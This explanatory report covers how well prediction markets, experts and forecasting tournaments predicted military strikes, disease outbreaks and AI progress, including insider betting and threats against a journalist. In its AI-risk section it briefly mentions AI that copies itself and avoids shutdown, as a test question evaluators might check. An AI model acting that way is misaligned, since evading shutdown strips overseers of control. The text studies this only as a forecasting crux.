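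Polymarket reported in 2025 that, one month before markets settled, its prices were on the right side of 50 cents 90.4% of the time. This figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because 74% of its Yes/No markets resolve No, and every Yes price below 50 cents in those markets counts as a correct call.

Low recall is compatible with the finding in *PNAS* that participants overestimate the chance of military conflict, because traders can overpay for many strikes that never happen and still price the few that do happen below 50 cents. Of the 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before one of the dated events, 35 had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day. Fan and colleagues measured prices but didn't ask why traders set them, so it is unknown whether fear caused these false alarms.

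Fan and colleagues then applied the log score to 282 ladders, day by day. Prices added 0.25 bits of information per day about whether an event would happen, compared with the base rate. They added 0.04 bits, roughly one eighth of the total, about when it would happen, compared with an even spread over the remaining days. The true timing figure could be zero, since the ladders come from only 45 separate conflicts or storylines. Nearly all the timing information came from days on which traders already thought the event more likely than not. For the 42 events where prices on the day before the event gave an expected date, that date was typically 18 days too late.

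Reading the whole ladder still gives better short-term warnings than reading one contract. Suppose an embassy wants a week's notice and treats any probability of 50% or more as an alarm. If it used only the single contract whose deadline is at least a week away, it would catch 44% of events, but only 24% of its alarms would be right. If it used the whole ladder, it would catch 19% of events, but 45% of its alarms would be right. The embassy would struggle to evacuate staff in time using either method.

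### Experts, crowds and a statistical model

The June 2025 strike is the standard example of traders forecasting better than experts. When President Trump said he was considering an attack, many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea, at least for the moment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets*, by the end of the week traders gave an attack a 58% chance and seven B-2 bombers were on their way.

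This is thin evidence, because it covers one event and the experts gave no probabilities that anyone could score. If traders were paying 58 cents while the bombers were in the air, part of that price may also reflect trades by people who knew about the mission. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that prices on several day-by-day contracts jumped in the hours before the strike. Eight accounts that had bought cheaply made a combined $1.8 million.

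Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi open *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* with a similar case. At the start of 2022, traders gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 43% chance, which many Western observers would have thought too high. The paper also reports stronger evidence from a real-money market that they ran in 2023 and 2024 on 55 geopolitical events, with about 300 traders in each of three rounds. Its prices were well calibrated and clearly separated events that happened from those that didn't. Their comparison with prediction polls somewhat favoured the market, though they call it far from conclusive.

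In the earlier IARPA tournament, markets beat the plain average of a poll's forecasts but lost to the poll once the organisers weighted and adjusted those forecasts. Strijbis and colleagues suspect that the tournament's traders were less motivated because they had no money at stake and the organisers put more effort into the polling teams.

Decker's finding that markets beat ViEWS also needs care because the two forecast different things. ViEWS, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) develops with Uppsala University, uses machine learning to forecast violence each month for up to three years ahead. Its forecast for 2026 put the highest numbers of battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Leaving Iran out of those five was not a missed warning, because ViEWS was predicting death tolls rather than whether Washington would order an air strike by a certain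 Saturday. Traders can react to the morning's news about such an order. ViEWS would be more useful than the markets to an aid agency planning next year's budget for Sudan.

### Bets placed hours before the attack

In the hours before the February attack, six new Polymarket accounts bought the 28 February contract, some for as little as 10 cents, and made about $1.2 million. Mitts and Ofir (2026) report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that one account made about $553,000 after placing its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance.

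Someone who knows the date of an attack gains most from the contract with the tightest deadline, because it usually has the lowest price. A winning bet returns ten times the stake if bought at 10 cents, but only 1.33 times at 75 cents. Polymarket has moved towards questions about exact days, which makes secrets about timing more valuable. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective calculated that, in a sample of contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a winning $1,000 bet earned about $9,000 on single-day contracts and $1,325 on contracts lasting more than a week.

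Prosecutors have brought charges over bets on other military operations. In *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*, Lazarus describes the indictment of a US Army Special Forces master sergeant who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The soldier allegedly bet about $33,000 at roughly 7 cents a share and made more than $409,000. Israeli prosecutors have charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified intelligence to bet on the timing of Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025.

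The statistical evidence supports the same conclusion but is easier to overstate. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked at bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. Across all of Polymarket, 14% of these longshots won, compared with 52% in markets on military action. At those prices, no more than about 35% should win. But a single surprise attack settles many contracts at once, and every longshot bet on it wins, so the 52% is based on far fewer independent events than bets.

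Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets for accounts whose bets were unusually large, profitable, one-sided and well timed. The bets they flagged won 69.9% of the time and earned an estimated $143 million in abnormal profit. Some of that success came from the screening itself, since profit was one of the criteria. They also acknowledge that they cannot see a trader's losing bets or hedges elsewhere, or rule out coincidence. An analyst named Waisman traced $2.4 million in winnings, nearly all from bets on US military operations, to nine accounts that were right 98% of the time. But Waisman told ForkLog, "We have no evidence that they are military or Americans at all."

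Some people argue that if the aim is a good forecast, insiders should trade, because they know the answer and will move the price towards it. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called it "a good thing" that markets draw in closely held information. In *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, the law professor I. Nelson Rose (2026) accepts that insiders make these markets better predictors but calls the practice "ethically repulsive".

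The Iran prices give this argument little support. The day before the attack, the contract stood at 7 cents. About an hour before the news, when one of the bettors who looked best informed entered the market, it still implied only a 17% chance. Insiders make the most money by buying late and quietly, before the price rises, which leaves the public little time to benefit. Fan and colleagues also found that recent purchases by new accounts, very large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing did not help predict an event within days once they controlled for the current price. They caution that profits from good timing are not in themselves a sign of inside knowledge.

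Secret information could still do harm if it leaks through a market. Lazarus points out that foreign intelligence services can study Polymarket's public trading records and could tip off the target of an operation. Prices can also mislead people in danger. Waisman said civilians had checked Polymarket during the strikes on Iran to decide whether to spend the night in a bunker.

*Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Hanke and Koppl, 2026) argues that when powerful people can both bet on an outcome and decide it, ordinary traders gain more by watching those people than by studying the situation, so the price reflects less independent research. The problem would affect markets on wars and interest rates but not on hurricanes.

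### Arguments over what happened

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem and hurt nobody. Bettors had put more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about which days Iran would strike Israel, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Fabian's report that a warhead had reached the ground therefore determined who would be paid.

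Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) reports that strangers first wrote to Fabian asking for a correction. Somebody circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree to one, and a bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him to make it. Then a man calling himself Haim sent death threats with a deadline, saying that Fabian was about to cost his group $900,000. Fabian did not change the report. He later told WNYC's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics* that he worried about journalists who "could be pressured to change their reporting if they're promised winnings".

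The threats exposed a weakness of contracts on war, whose settlement often depends on a few reporters and on officials who have reasons to mislead. Polymarket's procedure can determine who gets paid without establishing what happened. Somebody proposes an outcome, any participant can dispute it, and holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputes.

The wording of a question can also cause disputes. In April, bettors disagreed over how to settle US-Iran ceasefire contracts that had drawn more than $170 million. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that well-timed bets by new accounts had raised suspicions in this market too.

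### The market the Pentagon cancelled in 2003

The DARPA project that appalled members of Congress in 2003, the Policy Analysis Market, would have let people trade forecasts about the Middle East. Sample screens on its website listed events such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan publicly denounced the plan. Lazarus recalls that opponents called it a "federal betting parlor". The Pentagon dropped the project the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, soon resigned.

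The economist Robin Hanson, who helped to design the market, has defended it ever since. He says the notorious examples were only illustrations, and that most trading would have concerned broad trends such as unrest, economic growth and military activity in eight countries. He argues that the planned stakes were too small to make an attack worth committing for profit, and that a terrorist who bet on one would have given the authorities a warning. He also argues that governments already pay analysts and informants to estimate the chances of violent events, and that paying them through bets is no more shameful if it saves lives.

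The point about small stakes was a good answer to the critics of 2003, but it does not apply to today's exchanges, where $90 million changed hands on one date. War on the Rocks warns that people who can profit from war have a reason to prolong it. GZERO Media's *The Case Against Political Prediction Markets* imagines a commander who retreats a day early to win a bet, and a diplomat who bets that the talks he is leading will fail. The American and Israeli charges concern the use of secrets and do not allege that anyone altered a military operation for money. But the pressure on Fabian shows that some bettors will try to change a result when enough money depends on it.

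Many people are revolted by these bets partly because they think it is wrong to treat someone's death as a chance to win money, even if the bet affects nothing and the forecast is excellent. Defenders can reply that oil traders and arms investors also profit from wars, but critics may decide that those profits are wrong too.

Officials remained interested in the idea after the market was cancelled. In the 2010s, the US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market on their classified network. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, more than 4,000 users made over 190,000 trades on it. Public anger had ended the earlier market, which outsiders could see and which limited the stakes. Private companies later built open markets on war without such limits on stakes.

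### What American rules allow

In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) block contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The law says that the agency "may" do so, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. According to the law firm Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, officials first ask whether the contract depends on an event, then whether it involves one of the listed activities, and finally whether it is against the public interest. The agency can therefore allow a contract on war if it does not find the contract against the public interest.

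On 4 December 2026 the agency approved a final rule on these judgments. The rule sets up a 90-day review, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), and takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The agency's power to make these judgments covers exchanges registered with it. But the soldier in the Maduro case allegedly used Polymarket's offshore exchange, which was supposed to bar Americans after a 2022 settlement. Anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet and software that hides their location could get in.

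Members of Congress have proposed going further. One bill, the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, would forbid federal officials and staff to bet on government action when they have inside information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that it would have prevented the cases they studied, since other laws already bind soldiers and some of the bettors may be foreigners. Another bill, the BETS OFF Act, would ban all betting on war. That would remove the reward for leaking an attack plan, at least on exchanges that American authorities can reach. It would also remove prices that, according to Asterisk, are useful to energy traders and shipping companies during a war.

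## Forecasting outbreaks: COVID-19, measles and hantavirus

A new epidemic can frighten people as much as a war, but nobody plans it in secret, and health agencies publish case counts as it spreads, so forecasters can check short-range predictions within days. In early 2020 they had little other evidence about COVID-19. The closest recent precedent, the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, had killed fewer people in total than COVID-19 had by mid-February.

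### What forecasting crowds expected in early 2020

On 28 January 2020, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project asked visitors to its public website how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March. The count was then about 2,800. On 20 February the company's superforecasters, who were considering the same question, gave a 3% chance to a total above 200,000, and according to the Winton Centre's *New blog* they saw no reason to change that two weeks later. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that on 13 March, after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic, they still gave an 86% chance to a total between 100,000 and 200,000 and only 13% to anything higher. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) records that the question closed at "More than 200,000" on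 19 March.

The way case counts grow helps to explain the miss. On 12 March the WHO had counted 125,288 cases, about 7,000 more than the day before. Eurasia Group calculated that the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March at the current rate, but warned that growth could speed up. If the daily number of new cases rose from 7,000 by 10% a day, the total by that date would be about 213,000.

One miss can't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but the people who wrote the questions made the same mistake. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) opened on 21 February and covered deaths up to 1 June. Its highest answer option was "More than 5,500", a figure the death toll passed on 15 March, eleven weeks before the end date. Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will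 be* (2020) opened on 19 January with a scale that stopped at 100,000 infections. Forecasters gave a 79% probability to a number above that limit, but had no way to say how far above.

Metaculus replaced that question with one whose scale went up to a billion. When Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before* (2020) closed on 28 March, the median forecast for infections by the end of the year was 331 million, with a 29% chance of more than a billion. The outcome was above a billion, so the median was too low again, but forecasters already expected the virus to reach a large part of the world when confirmed cases were still below a million.

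Metaculus' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths depended heavily on which deaths were counted. Metaculus' *How many deaths related to COVID-19 will be reported, as opposed to* (2020), which closed in September, had a median forecast of 1.51 million deaths reported to the WHO by the end of 2020. The outcome was 1.80 million. Metaculus' *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel* (2020) covered the estimated true toll. Its median was 2.04 million when it closed in November, but the estimate that settled it in 2022 was 5.08 million. Much of the second error probably came from misjudging how many deaths had gone unrecorded rather than the epidemic itself.

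### Experts and the public

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Each person made four forecasts for the end of the year, each with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. If a group was well calibrated, about 75% of its ranges would contain the true answer.

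| | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' ranges containing outcome | Laypeople's ranges containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

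The experts were overconfident, and the public was much more so. Laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test did a little better than the rest, but their forecast ranges still contained the outcome only 10% to 27% of the time.

Fear does not explain the public's errors well. The typical layperson thought the virus was several times deadlier than it was, but expected only about one twenty-fifth of the infections that occurred, and so forecast too few deaths. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the death rates simply because they had seen early estimates. They also cite a German survey from mid-March 2020, in which the median forecast for the whole year's deaths was passed 16 days later. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, experts erred in the opposite direction, and four of seven published best-case scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. In both epidemics,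 forecasters stated ranges that were too narrow.

The British survey probably exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat. Participants gave a single best guess before their range, which tends to keep the range close to the guess. The four questions were also related, so someone who underestimated the spread would probably get both infections and deaths wrong. The experts were volunteers from social media, including 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists.

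### Specialists, practised forecasters and models

Disease modellers also had trouble forecasting, even a week ahead. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed modellers in the United States 13 times between February and May 2020, when few public forecasts from computer models were available. Recchia and colleagues checked some of the answers. On 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers gave a combined 80% range of about 7,000 to 24,000 reported US cases by 22 March, but the count reached 33,404. For 29 March, the top of the range was 81,500 and the count was 139,061.

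The same specialists did better on the whole year. McAndrew and Reich (2020) report that in March and April the specialists expected 150,000 to 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year and considered nearly a million plausible. The official count was 379,705. In early May the modellers' median was 256,000, with an 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. The Metaculus median was 197,000, with a range of 120,000 to 460,000. The modellers' median was closer, but the Metaculus range was much narrower and still contained the outcome. Recchia and colleagues cite another comparison in which Metaculus forecasters appear to have beaten the modellers on several COVID-19 questions, so neither group is clearly ahead on this evidence.

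Modellers have a fair excuse for missing a year-end total, which depended on lockdowns that governments had not yet decided on. They have less excuse for getting a one-week forecast wrong, because many of the people who would test positive that week already had the virus.

Once computer models were common, people forecast better than them on some questions but not others. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three direct comparisons, one on flu-like illness in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Europe. People tended to forecast cases better than the individual models chosen for comparison. In the two COVID-19 studies, however, the combined human forecast of deaths was worse than the combined model forecast, even when only self-declared experts were included. A likely reason is that deaths follow infections by weeks, so models can predict them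 from cases already reported, while new cases depend on behaviour, policy and testing.

### Influenza and measles on Polymarket

Those crowds had no money at stake. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tested whether Polymarket's traders did better. They took 16 weekly contracts on the cumulative US influenza hospitalisation rate, from January to May 2026, and compared the prices with forecasts from FluSight, a project in which research groups send weekly forecasts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). FluSight combines these into a single forecast, called an ensemble.

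The market ranked near the 17th percentile, so roughly five in six of the models did better. (A caption in the paper gives slightly different ranks, the 14th percentile by Brier score and the 23rd by log score.) The ensemble beat the market on all three scoring rules that Dudley and Magdaleno used.

A poor forecast can still improve an average if its errors differ from the others', so Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the two forecasts:

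combined forecast = α × ensemble + (1 − α) × market

By both the Brier score and the log score, the best α was 1, which gives the market no weight. By a third measure, the best weight for the market was 18%, but including it improved the score by less than 1%, which could easily be chance. This is fairly damning for the market, because choosing the weight after seeing the outcomes should have favoured the mixture.

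For measles, which has no equivalent of FluSight, the benchmark was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series of numbers from its own past values. ARIMA beat the market in every month from January to April 2026, with a log score about 34% better on average, even though traders could see the same case counts and also read the news.

Traders had some money on outcomes that could no longer happen. A cumulative rate cannot fall, yet in the first influenza contract 7.84% of the probability was on values below the latest published figure. That share dropped to around 1% within a few weeks but never reached zero. As with the 9-cent price for Trump after the 2020 election, the error persisted because correcting it paid so little. A trader who sold one contract on every impossible range would have collected about 8 cents. Trading averaged only $15,000 to $25,000 a week, and even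 selling 20,000 of each would have earned less than $1,600.

The study covers only one exchange, one flu season and four months of measles contracts. Dudley and Magdaleno say their method favoured the market because they averaged its prices over each contract's whole life, including late prices that reflected newer data. But any prices set before the models' weekly deadline reflected less information than the models had, so the market's overall advantage is uncertain. Some disease contracts also attract more money than the ones in the study. Accrue's *Measles cases in U.S. in 2026?* shows $7.7 million traded on Polymarket's contracts for the full year's cases, and nobody has yet scored those against a model.

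Semafor, citing New Scientist, reported in April 2026 that markets often outperform epidemiological models. That may be true of weak individual models, but the FluSight comparison tests markets directly against good ones.

Traders in the 2024 presidential race had easier competition than flu traders did. Poll-based election models stayed close to 50%, which left room for anyone who read the evidence better, while influenza forecasters have detailed hospital data and many research teams whose errors partly cancel. Markets can still keep up with strong public models because traders can copy them, and temperature traders have beaten the best public weather forecast. Flu traders could have copied FluSight but did worse than it, which suggests that very few people with the relevant knowledge were trading, much as in the thinly traded House contracts of 2024.

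More money might attract such people, but apart from the objections to betting on deaths, Dudley and Magdaleno worry that it would draw epidemiologists away from improving disease surveillance. The exchanges are expanding anyway. EconoTimes' *Kalshi and Polymarket Add U.S. Measles Contracts as Health Markets Expand* (2026) reports new measles contracts on both exchanges in November.

### The hantavirus scare of May 2026

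In early May 2026, news broke of a hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but the strain on board, Andes virus, can occasionally pass from person to person. Three passengers died, according to Medical Daily's *Hantavirus Cruise Ship Outbreak 2026* (2026), and 18 Americans went into quarantine. PolitiFact (2026) reports that some strains kill close to 40% of patients, but that experts saw no evidence that the virus spreads or mutates easily.

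Polymarket opened a contract on 4 May that would pay out if the WHO explicitly called a hantavirus outbreak a "pandemic" by the end of the year. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* gives the price as 19% after the first reports and 5% on 1 June. The early peak is uncertain. OutbreakWatch's *Why is the Polymarket hantavirus pandemic probability changing?* (2026) describes a jump to 38% on 5 May, but a snapshot in Orrery's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?* (2026), taken just after midnight GMT on 7 May, shows a price of 8 cents (8%), up from less than 6 cents a day earlier. The snapshot also shows only about $253,000 in total trading, so a few worried or risk-taking buyers could have moved the price a long way.

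A perfect forecaster's probabilities would often fall as these did, from 19% to 5%, so the fall alone doesn't show that panic was wearing off. If the chance of a pandemic really is 19%, none follows about four times out of five, and the forecast has to come down as reassuring evidence arrives. In odds, the fall is from 0.235 to 0.053, which would be rational after seeing evidence about four and a half times as likely if no pandemic was coming as if one was. Several weeks without wider spread could easily be evidence that strong. Overreaction would be evident only if, across many outbreaks given about a 19% chance, far fewer than 19% became pandemics.

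There are better reasons to think the price was too high. Vaithi Arumugaswami, an infectious-disease researcher, told Scientific American that the chance of a global outbreak was "very, very low". The epidemiologist Bill Hanage thought the trading might reflect anxiety left over from COVID-19, in which case the price measured public feeling more than the risk from the virus.

A comparison with Kalshi also suggests that either Polymarket's price was too high or Kalshi's was too low. Around 1 June, Kalshi traders gave a 7% chance that the WHO would declare hantavirus an international public-health emergency, a much lower bar than a pandemic. The WHO would almost certainly declare an emergency before or alongside a pandemic, so Kalshi's 7% and Polymarket's 5% together imply that about five in seven such emergencies would become pandemics. Yet the WHO has declared emergencies over Zika, Ebola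 and mpox without calling any of them a pandemic.

The outbreak, which reached 13 cases, was over by early July, according to Eastman's *Hantavirus Outbreak Connected to Cruise Ship is Officially Over* (2026). Yet in late August, after $17.9 million of trading, Polymarket's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?* (2026) still showed a 3% to 4% chance. The contract runs until 31 December, so it has no result yet. Someone who bet against a pandemic at 96 cents in August would earn about 4% in four months, which is more than most savings accounts pay. The cost of tying up money therefore explains only part of the remaining price. Traders may also have feared a strange ruling on the WHO's wording, or some buyers may have liked a cheap long shot.

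## Forecasting AI: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and after

People who forecast whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 have no earlier cases to consult and may never find out who was right, whereas epidemic forecasters can check their work against new case counts every week. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works, brought together 169 people to make and debate such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explains that policy debates already assume these risks are large enough to matter, though hardly anyone states the probability they start from. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for forecasts and for explanations that would persuade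 other people to change their views in the right direction.

From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear war and climate worked on 172 questions over four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which takes its estimates of future biological catastrophes from the tournament, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after more debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

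The organisers had to reward accuracy on questions that nobody could settle for decades. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will answer. They also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations. A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that if everyone shares an error, the people who predict that error best get the highest scores. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. However, superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, and they are a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

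### How far apart the groups stayed

The table shows the median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Of all the risks, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once an embarrassing score became less likely.

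Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The first pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger in the 2040s would give ordinary forecasts for 2024.

The format may also have discouraged persuasion. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave threat, while only 9% of the superforecasters had. Another expert sample might have given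 a different median.

Estimates of probabilities this small depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. Nobody ran the same test on the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but even a much weaker effect could exceed the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

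Despite that gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they apparently considered work on AI more underfunded.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls among 22 people the researchers chose because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

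The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not credit the discussions for their changes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so lack of effort does not explain the remaining disagreement. The researchers also judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

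The participants then searched for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that even one of the top cruxes would close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

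A hypothetical example shows why strong evidence can have so little effect. A sceptic who moved from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding would have raised their estimate tenfold, but it would still be only a twentieth of the concerned group's 20%. The researchers add that a question whose answer could remove most of the disagreement would probably have reduced it somewhat already, because each side would have taken the likely answer into account.

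The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one severe outcome, such as extinction or a major fall in population, over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

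These numbers depended on each group's choice of precedent. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither set of past cases is obviously the right one for AI, and no forecasting technique can determine which to use.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the organisers could settle 38 of the 172 questions. These covered subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists four of the AI results, with the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

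| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Few people feel fear or loyalty about a reading test, so strong emotion is an unlikely cause of these errors.

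Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were thus more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The same pattern would appear if the experts simply expected more from every technology, so their advantage on AI is weaker evidence that they understood AI better.

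Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not more accurate than the trend rule.

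The no-change rule benefited from questions about rare events that didn't happen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that such a rule works only until such an event happens, and gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who correctly says 2% receives a Brier penalty of 0.0004 each year without a catastrophe, while one who says 0% receives none. After 49 such years, the second forecaster still has the lower total penalty. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the totals become 0.98 for the first forecaster and 1.00 for the second, putting the better forecaster ahead for the first time.

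The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, although the institute had hoped it would. Only some of the questions concerned AI, so this was a weak test of judgment about AI in particular.

Underestimating AI progress affects forecasts of extinction risk, but it can't explain most of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was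 a sixth of the experts'. The remaining difference concerns what such AI would do, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of their errors are understandable. Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT. The institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compares 18 months of forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with what happened.

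| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
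| Share of work tasks done with AI help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, usually slightly. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and did not score the whole panel. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Their errors were mainly about what AI could do and how much money it would earn.

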